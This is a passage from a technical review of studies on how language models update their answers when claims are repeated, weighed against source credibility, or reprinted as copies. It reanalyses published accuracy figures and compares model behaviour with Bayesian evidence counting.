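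The next table repeats this calculation for several cases. The last column shows the accuracy of always making the same guess. This accuracy is given as a range because the published scores don't show how many errors were missed flips and how many were false alarms.

| Model, type of change and N | Accuracy | F1 | TP | TN | Fixed guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B, Transfer, 500 | 96.1 | 98.0 | 95.6 | 0.5 | "flip": 95.6–99.5 |
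| Qwen3-4B, Mislead, 750 | 79.1 | 87.1 | 70.6 | 8.5 | "flip": 70.6–91.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Transfer, 500 | 88.8 | 91.7 | 61.9 | 26.9 | "flip": 61.9–73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mislead, 500 | 76.3 | 63.4 | 20.5 | 55.8 | "no flip": 55.8–79.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Correct, 500 | 72.2 | 22.2 | 4.0 | 68.2 | "no flip": 68.2–96.0 |

For the five models other than Qwen2.5-1.5B, TN is below 2% in 36 of the 45 pairs of accuracy and F1, and never above about 9%. Either nearly every answer flipped, leaving hardly any resistant answers to identify, or some answers resisted and the method wrongly predicted that they would flip. In both cases, the scores for these models provide almost no evidence that the method can recognise an answer that repetition won't change, even though the paper's central claim is that such answers exist.

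Qwen2.5-1.5B provides better evidence, because many of its answers didn't flip. On Transfer with 500 copies, the method was right 88.8% of the time, at least 15 points more than always guessing "flip". It kept a clear advantage with 750 and 1,000 copies. On Mislead the comparison is inconclusive, because the fixed guess could be slightly better or much worse. On Correct the method did poorly. Of the cases with a predicted or actual flip, only about one in eight had both. The method therefore has some predictive power, but the clear evidence for it comes from one type of change in the smallest model, which was also the furthest from convergence on OpenBookQA.

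That model's results on Correct look odd. Accuracy rose from 63.7% with 750 copies to 98.8% with 1,000, and F1 rose from 20.1% to 99.4%. The formula implies that at least 59% of the answers had not flipped after 750 copies, but at most about 12% had not after 1,000, even allowing for rounding. If both results cover the same questions, nearly half of the answers or more flipped between 750 and 1,000 copies. The model's scores for Transfer and Mislead hardly changed over that interval. The jump may be real, but the two results may also cover different questions, or one may be a mistake. The jump also raises the mean accuracy for Correct with 1,000 copies, which would be 76.4% instead of 82.2% if this model's accuracy had stayed at 63.7%.

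The calculation assumes that accuracy and F1 come from the same set of cases and that a flip is the positive outcome. If accuracy and F1 are averages over several sets of questions, the formula is only approximate. Hu and colleagues don't specify which outcome is positive. If it is "no flip", the "flip" and "no flip" labels in the table swap. The five models would then have hardly any correctly predicted flips, and always guessing "no flip" would do about as well as the method.

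It is also unclear whether Transfer, Mislead and Correct describe the two answers being compared or actual changes from one to the other. If Hu and colleagues had selected only cases in which the answer changed, there would be no correctly predicted non-flips (TN). Qwen2.5-1.5B has many, so this kind of selection is unlikely.

### Comparison with persuasion benchmarks

Hu and colleagues also compare their estimates with results on four benchmarks of persuasion and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. For each model, they report the average size of the estimated gap and interpret a smaller average as greater stability. They also report an amplification ratio, the share of answers misled after five turns of conversation divided by the share misled after one. The table lists both numbers for each benchmark.

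| Benchmark and measure | Falcon3-7B | Falcon3-3B | Mistral-7B | Apollo-1-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYCON, ratio | 0.57 | ∞ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 4.25 |
| SYCON, average gap | 3.26 | 0.49 | 3.63 | 3.15 | 6.28 | 0.13 |
| Farm, ratio | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Farm, average gap | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.93 | 4.18 | 7.31 | 3.22 |
| BeHonest, ratio | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
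| BeHonest, average gap | 1.79 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 2.55 | 4.09 | 0.62 |
| SycoEval, ratio | 0.74 | 2.57 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 2.67 |
| SycoEval, average gap | 1.95 | 0.42 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 8.42 | 0.59 |

Hu and colleagues describe the trends as broadly consistent, apart from a few highlighted cases. If so, models with higher ratios should also have larger gaps. Spearman's rank correlation tests this by comparing the order of the models on the two measures, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The values calculated from the table are −0.49 for SYCON, −0.20 for Farm, −0.37 for BeHonest and −0.43 for SycoEval. These negative correlations don't support the claimed agreement, but they don't show that the measures disagree either, because correlations of this size can easily arise by chance with only six models.

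Leaving out Qwen2.5-1.5B and Falcon3-3B changes the correlations to 0.63, 0.00, 0.32 and 0.80. These look better, but only four models remain, and the two excluded models can be identified as exceptions only after seeing the results.

The ratio is also a poor measure of stability, because it measures growth between turns, not how many answers change. A model that changes its answer on 60% of questions at the first turn and on no others later has a ratio of 1, while a far more resistant model that goes from 1% to 4% has a ratio of 4. Hu and colleagues took the ratio from *The Earth is Flat because* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which tested how well models resist misinformation in conversation. There, simple repetition gave GPT-4 a ratio of 2.00 and ChatGPT a ratio of 1.59 on one set of questions. Yet over the whole study, GPT-4 abandoned 20.7% of its correct answers and ChatGPT 50.1%.

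Two of the published ratios, 0.57 and 0.74 for Falcon3-7B, can't come from the original procedure. Xu and colleagues ended a conversation as soon as the model adopted a wrong answer, so the share of misled answers could never shrink from turn to turn, and the ratio could never fall below 1. Their conversations also ended after four turns at most, not five. Hu and colleagues must have counted misled answers differently, perhaps by letting models return to the correct answer.

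The average gap isn't a clear measure of stability either. If it ignores the sign, a model whose gap stays at −6 counts as less stable than one whose gap reaches +1, even though only the second changes its answer. Models also differ in the scale of their logits, which may be why Qwen3-4B has the largest average gap on all four benchmarks. Flip rates would be easier to compare across models, because they depend only on which answer scores higher.

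## How much each further message adds

A logit gap measured after a thousand copies shows the model's final preference between answers, but not how much the second or third copy contributed. Kawada and Kellis, at MIT, propose a formula for the effect of a single message, which can be applied repeatedly to predict the effect of a series. They tested it in more than ten million trials on twelve instruction-trained models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The trials covered eight kinds of problem, from arithmetic and logic to genetics and quantum mechanics.

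In the main experiment, nine of the models received an arithmetic problem, such as 4 × 28 + 15 (which equals 127), together with a proposed answer. The proposed answer came either from the user ("my calculator showed 137") or from the output of a calculator tool. The models had to reply with a number without reasoning first.

### A weight and a push

Let q(y) be the probability the model gives to answer y before the message, and p(y) the probability afterwards. Kawada and Kellis assume that a message proposing answer v changes the probabilities in two ways:

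1. It raises every answer's probability to the power w. If w is below 1, this shrinks the differences between answers.
2. It multiplies the result for v, and only for v, by exp(b).

The probabilities then have to be rescaled to sum to one. The rescaling cancels out of the log-odds, which gives the law:

final log-odds = w × prior log-odds + b

In these experiments, the log-odds compare the proposed answer with the correct one. We call w the prior weight and b the push. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by a likelihood and leaves the prior's exponent at 1, so a Bayesian reader has a prior weight of 1.

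Kawada and Kellis measured the weight, w, by showing each model several wrong values for the same problem and comparing the log-odds with and without the message. The weight is the slope of the final log-odds against the prior log-odds. It ranged from 0.20 in Qwen3-4B to about 0.65 in Llama-3.3-70B. Across 51 combinations of model and subject outside arithmetic, it lay between 0.13 and 0.69. The law is an approximation, because the message also made other answers more likely, especially ones near the proposed value.

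A weight below 1 suggests that the models make too little use of what they already knew, but it isn't proof of bad reasoning. For a Bayesian reader, the push towards a wrong value v is

b = ln(r / (1 − r)) − ln ν(v)

where r is the chance that the source is right and ν(v) is the share of its mistakes that land on v. If the source tends to make the same slips as the reader, a slip that the reader finds plausible is also a common one for the source. Reports of it then deserve a smaller push, which lowers the measured slope even for a perfect Bayesian.

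This defence fits a human source better than a calculator, so the weight on the prior log-odds should be closer to 1 for tool outputs. In all nine models, it was instead lower when the value came from the tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from the user (0.30 to 0.85). The weight of 0.00 was for Gemma-4-E4B, whose final log-odds after a tool output didn't depend on the prior log-odds.

### Why a half-believed claim succeeds more often

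With a weight of 0.4 and a push of 6, a claim with prior log-odds of −20 ends at −2 and fails, one at −10 ends at +2, and one at −2 ends at +5.2. Any claim that starts above −15 ends above zero, so the model adopts it. The least plausible of the three claims moves furthest, by 18, but still ends below zero. The model is therefore more likely to adopt a claim that starts out more plausible, although that claim's log-odds move less.

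A Bayesian would also adopt plausible claims more readily, and would distinguish them more sharply from implausible ones. With a weight of 1 and the same push, the three claims end at −14, −4 and +4.

Kawada and Kellis tested this with the models' own mistakes. They sampled 48 answers to each problem, found the most common wrong one, and compared it with other wrong values about equally far from the correct answer. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own typical mistake 65.4% of the time and the comparison values 6.4% of the time. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models adopted their typical mistakes about 99% of the time and the comparison values 63% to 66% of the time. Depending on the model, the typical mistake was already more probable than the correct answer on 77% to 96% of the problems tested. In those cases the message mostly reinforced an error instead of causing one, so a high adoption rate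 doesn't mean an equally high flip rate.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a number affects the answer more when the prompt offers it as the answer than when it merely appears in the prompt. The model gave the number as its answer on 85.7% of 133 problems when the prompt offered it as the answer, and on 33.1% when the same clause attached it to an unrelated problem. The number's log-probability rose by 2.1 nats in the first case and 0.1 in the second. In a Qwen model, it rose more when the number was attached to an unrelated problem, so pure copying may play a greater part in that model.

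The push also doesn't mean that the model has checked the claim. On a set of logic puzzles, all twelve models adopted 93% to 100% of the invalid solutions they were shown. The rates were as high for solutions that the same model had rejected when asked to check them separately. Having to answer immediately probably explains part of this. On electrical circuits, Gemma-4-31B adopted 93% of wrong proposals when it had to answer immediately. When it could work through the problem first, it adopted 45% of them in the third of its replies with the least working and 21% in the third with the most.

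### A second message

To extend the law to a series, Kawada and Kellis assume that each message acts on the log-odds left by the one before:

Lₙ = w·Lₙ₋₁ + b

The table starts from −20 and compares a model that has a weight of 0.4 with a Bayesian reader. Both have a push of 6.

| Messages | Weight 0.4 | Gain from the latest message | Bayesian, independent reports | Bayesian, exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
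| 0 | −20 | | −20 | −20 |
| 1 | −2 | 18 | −14 | −14 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 7.2 | −8 | −14 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 2.9 | −2 | −14 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 4 | −14 |

The second message flips the model's answer, whereas the Bayesian needs four independent reports and copies never suffice. Each gain is 0.4 times the previous one, so the log-odds approach a limit. In general,

Lₙ = L* + wⁿ(L₀ − L*), where L* = b / (1 − w)

which gives a limit of 10 in the example. The convergence theorem also implies a limit for exact copies, but here a handful of messages is enough to get close to it.

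The prior log-odds L₀ drop out of the limit because wⁿ shrinks to zero. Under plain iteration, any positive push therefore eventually flips the answer, however well the model knows the fact. Even with a push of 0.5, four messages move the log-odds from −20 to −7.5, −2.5, −0.5 and then +0.3, so the fourth flips the answer. This conflicts with the knowledge-drift experiment, in which GPT-4o kept most of its correct answers after ten copies of a false statement.

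The conflict goes away if copies push the log-odds less than first mentions do and also leave the existing log-odds almost unchanged, which means a weight near 1. With a weight of 0.4, even copies with no push would move log-odds of −2 to −0.8 and then to −0.32, shrinking the reference answer's lead towards a tie.

Kawada and Kellis first tested the iterated law with pairs of different messages, using 300 arithmetic problems for each of the nine models. Each pair combined tool outputs or user statements that named the same value or different ones. According to the law, two messages together should shift the log-odds by

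shift of both = shift of the first + shift of the second − (1 − w) × shift of the first

In the example, each message alone would produce a shift of 18, but the two together produce 25.2 instead of 36. The effect was sub-additive in all nine models, meaning that the second message added less than it would have alone. The measured discount was 39% to 71% of the first message's shift, compared with a predicted 47% to 91%.

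The law did worse at predicting which models would discount most. It predicted the smallest discount for Llama-3.3-70B, which had the largest measured one, and the largest for Qwen3-32B, which had the smallest. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured discounts, calculated from the published values, is −0.72. Sub-additivity is therefore well supported, but a low prior weight may not be its cause.

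The law also predicts that the order of messages matters. Suppose a tool output has a push of 10 and a user's statement has a push of 4, both for the same answer. The log-odds start at −20, and the prior has a weight of 0.4. If the tool output comes first, the log-odds go to +2 and then +4.8. If the user's statement comes first, they go to −4 and then +8.4. The later message counts for more because the first one's push becomes part of the prior, which is multiplied by 0.4 at the second message. A Bayesian with the same pushes would give the prior full weight and end at −6 in either order.

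Every model in the experiments showed this recency effect, but it was weaker than predicted. Reversing the order changed the log-odds by 0.08 to 0.44 nats for each nat of difference between the two pushes, whereas the law predicted 0.47 to 0.91. A model that is sensitive to order can still give good probabilities overall. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) moved one piece of evidence between four positions in a list of ten items, with neutral text in the other nine. The system whose estimate changed most with position, a classifier, also had the most accurate probabilities in the study.

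### The same message eight times

For exact copies, Kawada and Kellis repeated one tool output with a wrong value once, twice, four times and eight times. A Bayesian who knows that the later outputs are copies gives them no push, and *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) scores models against exact posteriors for dependent reports of this kind. Under the iterated law, by contrast, each copy adds w times as much as the one before, so

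shift after n copies = shift after one × (1 − wⁿ) / (1 − w)

The table shows the average measured shifts in nats. The last column applies this formula with each model's weight for tool outputs.

| Model | Tool weight | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies | Predicted for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 14.9 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.40 | 19.0 | 18.2 | 17.5 | 17.8 | 32 |
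| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.40 | 28.0 | 25.6 | 23.8 | 24.1 | 47 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.06 | 22.6 | 25.2 | 26.9 | 28.6 | 24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.26 | 14.6 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 12.0 | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.07 | 41.9 | 45.7 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.13 | 42.7 | 45.6 | 47.0 | 46.3 | 49 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.09 | 41.2 | 46.2 | 43.5 | 43.0 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.04 | 23.0 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 25.7 | 24 |

In the three Llama models and Gemma-4-31B, identical copies of a message added far less than the law predicts. Eight copies had a slightly smaller effect than one. Kawada and Kellis conclude that models largely discount identical repeats and may be sensitive to whether messages share a source.

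The other five models give this conclusion little support. Kawada and Kellis compare the curves with weights that match the average of the user and tool weights, although every repeated message was a tool output. The tool weights of these five models are so low that the law predicts an almost flat curve. The four Qwen models stayed within 3 nats of that prediction, and Gemma-4-E4B gained more than predicted.

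Kawada and Kellis also fitted w directly to the repetition curves and got values between 0.00 and 0.19. A fitted weight of zero could mean either that the first message erased the prior or that it had its normal effect and the later copies had none. Both would make the curve flat after the first message, and the fit can't distinguish them because it allows a separate push for each problem and wrong value.

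Extra copies of a message may have no further effect on a model's answer even if the model hasn't recognised them as copies, because the first one may already receive most of the relevant heads' attention. A useful comparison would be eight outputs from differently named tools, all reporting the same value. If the shift in the answer grew with those outputs but not with copies, recognition would be the better explanation.

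The result may not apply to other kinds of message, such as the false statements in the knowledge-drift experiment, where the second copy still mattered. The first tool output produced an average shift of at least 14.6 nats, far more than most claims need to become the most likely answer. A bare false sentence may instead leave many answers close to a tie. Copies matter most in those cases, which can be missed in an average over problems.

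### Different examples keep adding

When messages carry new information, their effect can keep growing for much longer. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave models up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. In each example, the user asks whether the model would say a given statement, and the model answers "Yes" or "No" as the persona would. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question as the persona would.

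If every example fits the persona, a simple Bayesian reader adds the same amount to its log-odds each time, so the log-odds grow in proportion to N, here the number of examples. Earlier work had found a slower pattern, in which the model's surprise at the n-th example, beyond a constant minimum, falls roughly as A/n^α. Adding this up over N examples gives about A·N^(1−α)/(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues therefore use

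log-odds = L₀ + c·N^(1−α)

where c is a constant that they fit to the data, along with L₀ and α. The discount comes from observed behaviour and not from Bayes' rule, so a good fit doesn't show that the model reasons as a Bayesian would.

Suppose that L₀ is −6, c is 1 and α is 0.5. The log-odds are then −6 plus the square root of N.

| Examples (N) | Log-odds | Probability of the persona's answer |
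|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 128 | 5.3 | 99.5% |

The probability of the persona's answer barely moves at first, then rises quickly and flattens near 100%. The log-odds rise smoothly instead, with each example adding less than the one before. The model switches to the persona's answer when the log-odds reach zero, at N* = (−L₀/c)^(1/(1−α)).

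Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which shifts the log-odds by a roughly constant amount. Across five personas, the formula's predictions closely matched the measurements in Llama-3.1-8B, with a correlation of 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the switching point N*. The correlation for the probabilities was also 0.98 in Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for personas that the models were already likely to adopt.

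These tests held out some steering strengths rather than the longest prompts, so they don't measure how well the formula extrapolates to more examples. It is also hard to tell from probabilities near 100% whether the log-odds are still rising. In the formula, the log-odds rise without limit, which is impossible in a transformer because the gap between its logits is bounded.

Other models and tasks don't all follow the same curve. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) estimated how much weight a record of n observations carries when 16 new ones follow. A Bayesian would give the record a weight of n. In Llama-3.1-8B, the weight rose and then flattened beyond 32 observations. In Qwen3-8B, it stayed flat. In Qwen3.8-27B, it grew in proportion to the record's length, at about a third of n.

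The persona examples differ from copies of a claim because each contains a new statement. The persona answers "Yes" to half of the statements in the full set and "No" to the other half, so the model can't do well by copying the more frequent word. It has to pick up what the answers have in common, and each new statement is another test of that pattern. A copy adds no test, because any pattern that fits the original also fits the copy. Repeating one example 128 times, with the same new question at the end, would show how much of the curve depends on this variety.

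## Repeated reports against credible sources

Most of the repeated claims so far had no named author or came from a single tool. When a model answers from search results, by contrast, each document has a publisher, and documents can disagree. The less credible claim may appear in more of them, so the model has to weigh the number of reports against the quality of their sources.

### Reading a source preference from two letters

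Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this on 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They made up all the facts and sources, so the models had no prior knowledge of either. A typical prompt contains two tables about a fictional woman, Sarah Kim, that differ only in her date of birth. One table's header names the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights as its source, and the other's names a social media user. The model has to reply with A or B, each standing for one of the two dates.

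For each of 7,440 such conflicts, they measured the preference for a source in three steps:

1. Show the two tables without sources and record the probability of A, normalised so that A and B sum to one.
2. Add the sources and record the probability of A again.
3. Subtract the first probability from the second.

If A has a probability of 55% without sources and 63% when its table comes from the registry, the preference for the registry over the user is +8 points. Subtracting the first figure from the second removes any existing preference for a particular date. Many models also favoured the first or the second table regardless of its contents, so Schuster and colleagues ran every conflict in both orders and averaged the results.

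### Which sources the models prefer

Government agencies ranked first overall, followed by newspapers, with named individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a high circulation and users with many followers. This preference disappeared when the same numbers appeared as article IDs, so the models weren't just responding to large numbers.

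All 13 models preferred a table from any of the four kinds of source to one marked "No source available", but that label may lower trust. When Schuster and colleagues left it out, almost all models still preferred tables from institutions to those with no source, though less strongly, and naming an individual had mixed effects. Attributing a statement to a vague source can weaken it. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, introduced the same new information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model set-ups, the second wording shifted the model's stated probability by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less than the first.

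A ranking by type of source reveals little about whether a model uses evidence of reliability. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models conflicting reports from two sources, one that had been right in 7 of 8 earlier cases and one that had been right in 4 of 8. They then swapped the records. With two possible answers, a source that is right half the time provides no information, so the model should favor whichever source has the better record.

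GPT-6 Sol's choices followed the swap completely, changing by 100 points. The change was 73 points for Grok 4.3, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for GPT-5.4 and 0 for Qwen3.8-27B. Yet when asked directly, all five models identified the source with the better record at least 98% of the time. So a model can identify the more reliable source without using that information when it answers.

### A second copy of the weaker report

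To compare the effects of repetition and credibility, Schuster and colleagues paired one government table with conflicting information from social media, which they presented in three ways. For each presentation, they measured how far the models' preference shifted from its value when each side had one table. The table below shows the averages over all models.

| Social media side | Shift, in points | Side preferred |
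|---|---|---|
| Same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 | social media |
| Same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 | social media |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 | government |

Two tables from one user had 89% of the effect of two tables from different users. Most of the reversal therefore comes from repeating the table rather than from a second user agreeing with the first. Repetition also worked even without any source. In most models, two unattributed copies outweighed one attributed table.

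Simple copying is less likely to explain this result than those of Hu and colleagues, who repeated the token whose logit they measured. Here the second table repeats the date, but the model answers with a letter, and Schuster and colleagues varied the order of the tables and the options. Copying could still affect the answer indirectly, if attention heads retrieve the repeated date more strongly and the model then picks the option that matches it.

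The reversal is clearly a mistake only when both tables come from the same user. Two independent users who agree can be better evidence than one government agency, because users who get a birth date wrong will rarely give the same wrong date. Suppose the agency is right 95% of the time, each user is right 60% of the time, and mistakes are spread evenly over the 364 other dates. Each user's report then adds ln(0.6 × 364/0.4), or 6.3, to the log-odds of the users' date against the agency's. The two reports together add 12.6, while the agency's report subtracts only 8.8, so the model should choose the users' date.

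If there were only two possible answers, each user would add 0.41 and the agency 2.94, so the answer should be the agency's date. The users' advantage in the first case also disappears if both copied the date from the same web page.

The strength of the original preference also matters, because a weak preference is easy to reverse. Gemma-3-4B's preference for government over social media was only 3.4 points, and repetition reversed it with a shift of 33.2 points. Its preference for government over no source was stronger, at 29.6 points, but repetition shifted it by 45.9 points and reversed it too.

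### Training a model to ignore the copy

Schuster and colleagues first instructed the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This reduced the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. The largest Llama model was an exception.

They then trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without the repeat:

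1. Keep one copy of the model fixed as the teacher. Add a small set of trainable parameters to a second copy, the student.
2. Build 1,500 pairs of prompts from 12 fictional entities, using only newspapers and named individuals as sources. One prompt in each pair has two tables, and the other repeats one of them at random.
3. Record the teacher's probabilities for A and B on the prompt without the repeat.
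4. Train the student to match those probabilities on both prompts.
5. Train for another 200 steps on prompts without repeats, to restore more of the original preferences.
6. When using the trained model, add an instruction to assess the credibility of the sources.

The quantity that training reduces in step 4 is

loss = 0.2 · D(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, no repeat) + 0.8 · D(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, repeat)

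where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the teacher gives the registry's date 70% and the student gives it only 40% once the other table appears twice, the second divergence is 0.18 nats. It falls to zero when the student also gives 70%.

The test used 361 new entities, with government and social media sources that had not appeared in training. The figures are averages over seven training runs.

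| Conflict | Effect of repetition, in points | Preference for government without repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.55 (−79.2%) | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 (−78.3%) | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The model kept about 72.5% of its preference for government over no source, although the training was meant to preserve that preference. Its preference for government over social media nearly tripled, which also departs from the teacher but favors the more credible source. The trained model also had the extra instruction, so these figures don't show the effect of the training alone.

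The training may also make the model discount real agreement. Afterward, its responses to two tables from different users were more similar to its responses to one table naming both users. This makes sense if the second user copied the first, but it discards evidence if the second user checked the date independently. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and Schuster and colleagues don't know whether it works outside their table format. In that format, deleting duplicate tables would solve the problem with less work. Deleting duplicates would be harder with real documents, which rarely match exactly.

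### One wire story in ten newspapers

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of them. They call this a lower bound because many articles' copies were not in the sample. They then tested whether models that judge whether a claim is true treat such copies as confirmation.

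The main test used 80 false claims about invented people, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima". Each report in the prompt gave an invented outlet's name and one sentence making the claim. The model then had to answer whether the claim was true. The models tested were Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), phi4 (14 billion), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all well behind current models.

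The table shows the percentage of false claims that each judge accepted. Without any report, no judge accepted more than 1%. Each copy came from a different outlet unless otherwise noted.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| 3 copies | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| 5 copies | 55 | 78 | 100 | 86 |
| 10 copies | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
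| 3 copies, all from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| 3 reports in different wordings | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 copies among 7 unrelated reports | 40 | 93 | 97 | 99 |
| 3 copies and a one-source note | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| 10 copies and a one-source note | 51 | 57 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 copies and a table of origins | 42 | 88 | 49 | 1 |

The judges had no prior information about the people and accepted true claims about them at nearly the same rates, so accepting one of these claims isn't an error in itself. The informative measure is the change in acceptance when a prompt adds copies but no new evidence.

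Reports had much less effect where the judges did have knowledge. For false claims that contradicted known facts, three copies raised acceptance from 6% or 7% to between 16% and 31% in phi4 and the two Gemini models. The same knowledge also kept these judges from accepting most genuine updates to known facts, with only 11% to 39% accepted after three copies.

### Several outlets or one

In the first four rows of the table, the number of outlets rises with the number of copies. Attributing all three copies to one outlet separates the two. Llama 3.2 then accepted none of the claims, compared with 71% when the same three sentences came from three outlets. Copying can't explain this difference, because the claim appears equally often in both prompts. The judges also had to answer "True" or "False", and the reports contain neither word.

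phi4 responded to both repetition and outlets. Its acceptance rose from 21% for one report to 62% for three copies from one outlet and 90% for three copies from three outlets. Flash accepted nearly everything after a single report, so more copies had little room to change its answers.

Copies and outlets both seemed to have little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, since its rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant. It did accept all the claims when the three reports were worded differently. But forcing a choice between "True" and "False" hid much of the effect of copies. When Metales and colleagues also allowed "Unsure", Pro answered "True" to 11% of the claims after one report and 59% after three copies, while phi4's share rose from 33% to 96%.

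No judge accepted claims more often when three identical reports came from Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News than when they came from invented outlets. With the real outlets, phi4 accepted only 55% of the claims and Pro 50%. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rival organisations may look suspicious.

### Fewer acceptances after ten copies

Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted far fewer claims after ten copies than after three. To test whether the longer prompt caused this, Metales and colleagues placed three copies among seven unrelated reports, which made the prompt as long as the one with ten copies. phi4 still accepted 93% of the claims, so length doesn't explain its drop. Llama 3.2 accepted 40%, close to its 44% after ten copies, so length could explain its whole drop.

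Part of phi4's drop comes from counting unfinished answers as not accepting the claim. With five or ten reports, phi4 sometimes began to reason and reached the length limit before giving a verdict. Excluding those cases raises its acceptance after ten reports from 50% to 61%, still well below the 90% after three.

Such a fall is compatible with the proof by Hu and colleagues, which allows the logit gap to rise and fall before it settles. A test with only one and ten copies would have missed the strongest effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no comparable fall, with acceptance rates of 64%, 76%, 86% and 85% for one, three, five and ten copies.

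### Notes on provenance

Without further information, a judge can't be sure that identical reports are copies, because two reporters could independently write a sentence as short as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima". Metales and colleagues therefore added a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as a single source. A judge that uses this information properly should accept about as many claims as it does after one report.

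The note had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4. After three copies, they still accepted 74% and 82% of the claims, far above their rates for one report. The note lowered Flash's acceptance to 79% with three copies and 20% with ten. A table that listed the same original wire story for every report, without telling the judge what to conclude, worked better than the note for Llama 3.2 and for Flash with three copies. The table had no significant effect on phi4 either.

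Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted no claims with the note, true or false, although it had accepted 64% of the false ones after a single report. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treats the note as a warning instead of counting sources. Its behaviour looks more reasonable in the version with "Unsure", where its answers differed little between one source and three copies of one source, as they should. Pro answered "Unsure" to every claim when the note was present and to 89% of claims after one report without a note.

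Notes that lowered trust still affected Pro much more than notes that raised it. When a note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. A false note that three identical copies were independent did not significantly raise any judge's acceptance. This asymmetry protects against some false claims, but a mistaken note could make the model reject true news.

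A more capable model may recognise that reports share an origin and still count them as independent evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 medical papers, some of which reported on the same clinical trial. When asked directly, GPT-5.5 picked out the paper from a separate trial in all 30 calls across three topics. But when asked to assess the evidence for a claim, it marked a second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation in all 15 calls.

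It handled exact repeats correctly, so it had trouble only with papers that differed in content but drew on the same trial. On one topic, Krishna and colleagues told the models either how the papers were related or a general rule about papers from the same study. Either one removed the error in GPT-5.5 but not in Qwen3-4B.

Software can also remove copies before the reports reach the judge. In a simulated news stream from which a small model kept learning, giving the judge only one report from each detected group of copies lowered the share of copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. The share of truths it accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

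### When it makes sense to count outlets

Counting outlets is reasonable when each one gathered or checked the information itself. Even a reprint can be some evidence if editors are less likely to run a false story. If outlets decide independently, and each reprints a true story 50% of the time and a false one 40% of the time, each reprint adds ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.22, to the log-odds of the claim. An independent report from a source that is right 80% of the time would add about six times as much. A reprint adds nothing if outlets print whatever an agency sends them.

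For full-length articles with nearly identical text, counting outlets is usually a mistake. Metales and colleagues labelled 150 of the pairs that their software had linked:

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner | 40 |
| Syndicated content | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| Article republished by an aggregator | 1 |
| False match, such as shared standard text | 27 |

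Different wording is better evidence of independence, but not proof. In another sample of article pairs with similar headlines and little shared text, they labelled 100 pairs as independent reports of the same event and 63 as coming from the same source. A judge that treats every new wording as a new source, as Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to do, would be wrong about many real pairs.

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) points out that mistaking a passed-on report for a new observation counts the same evidence twice, while mistaking a new observation for a passed-on report discards evidence.

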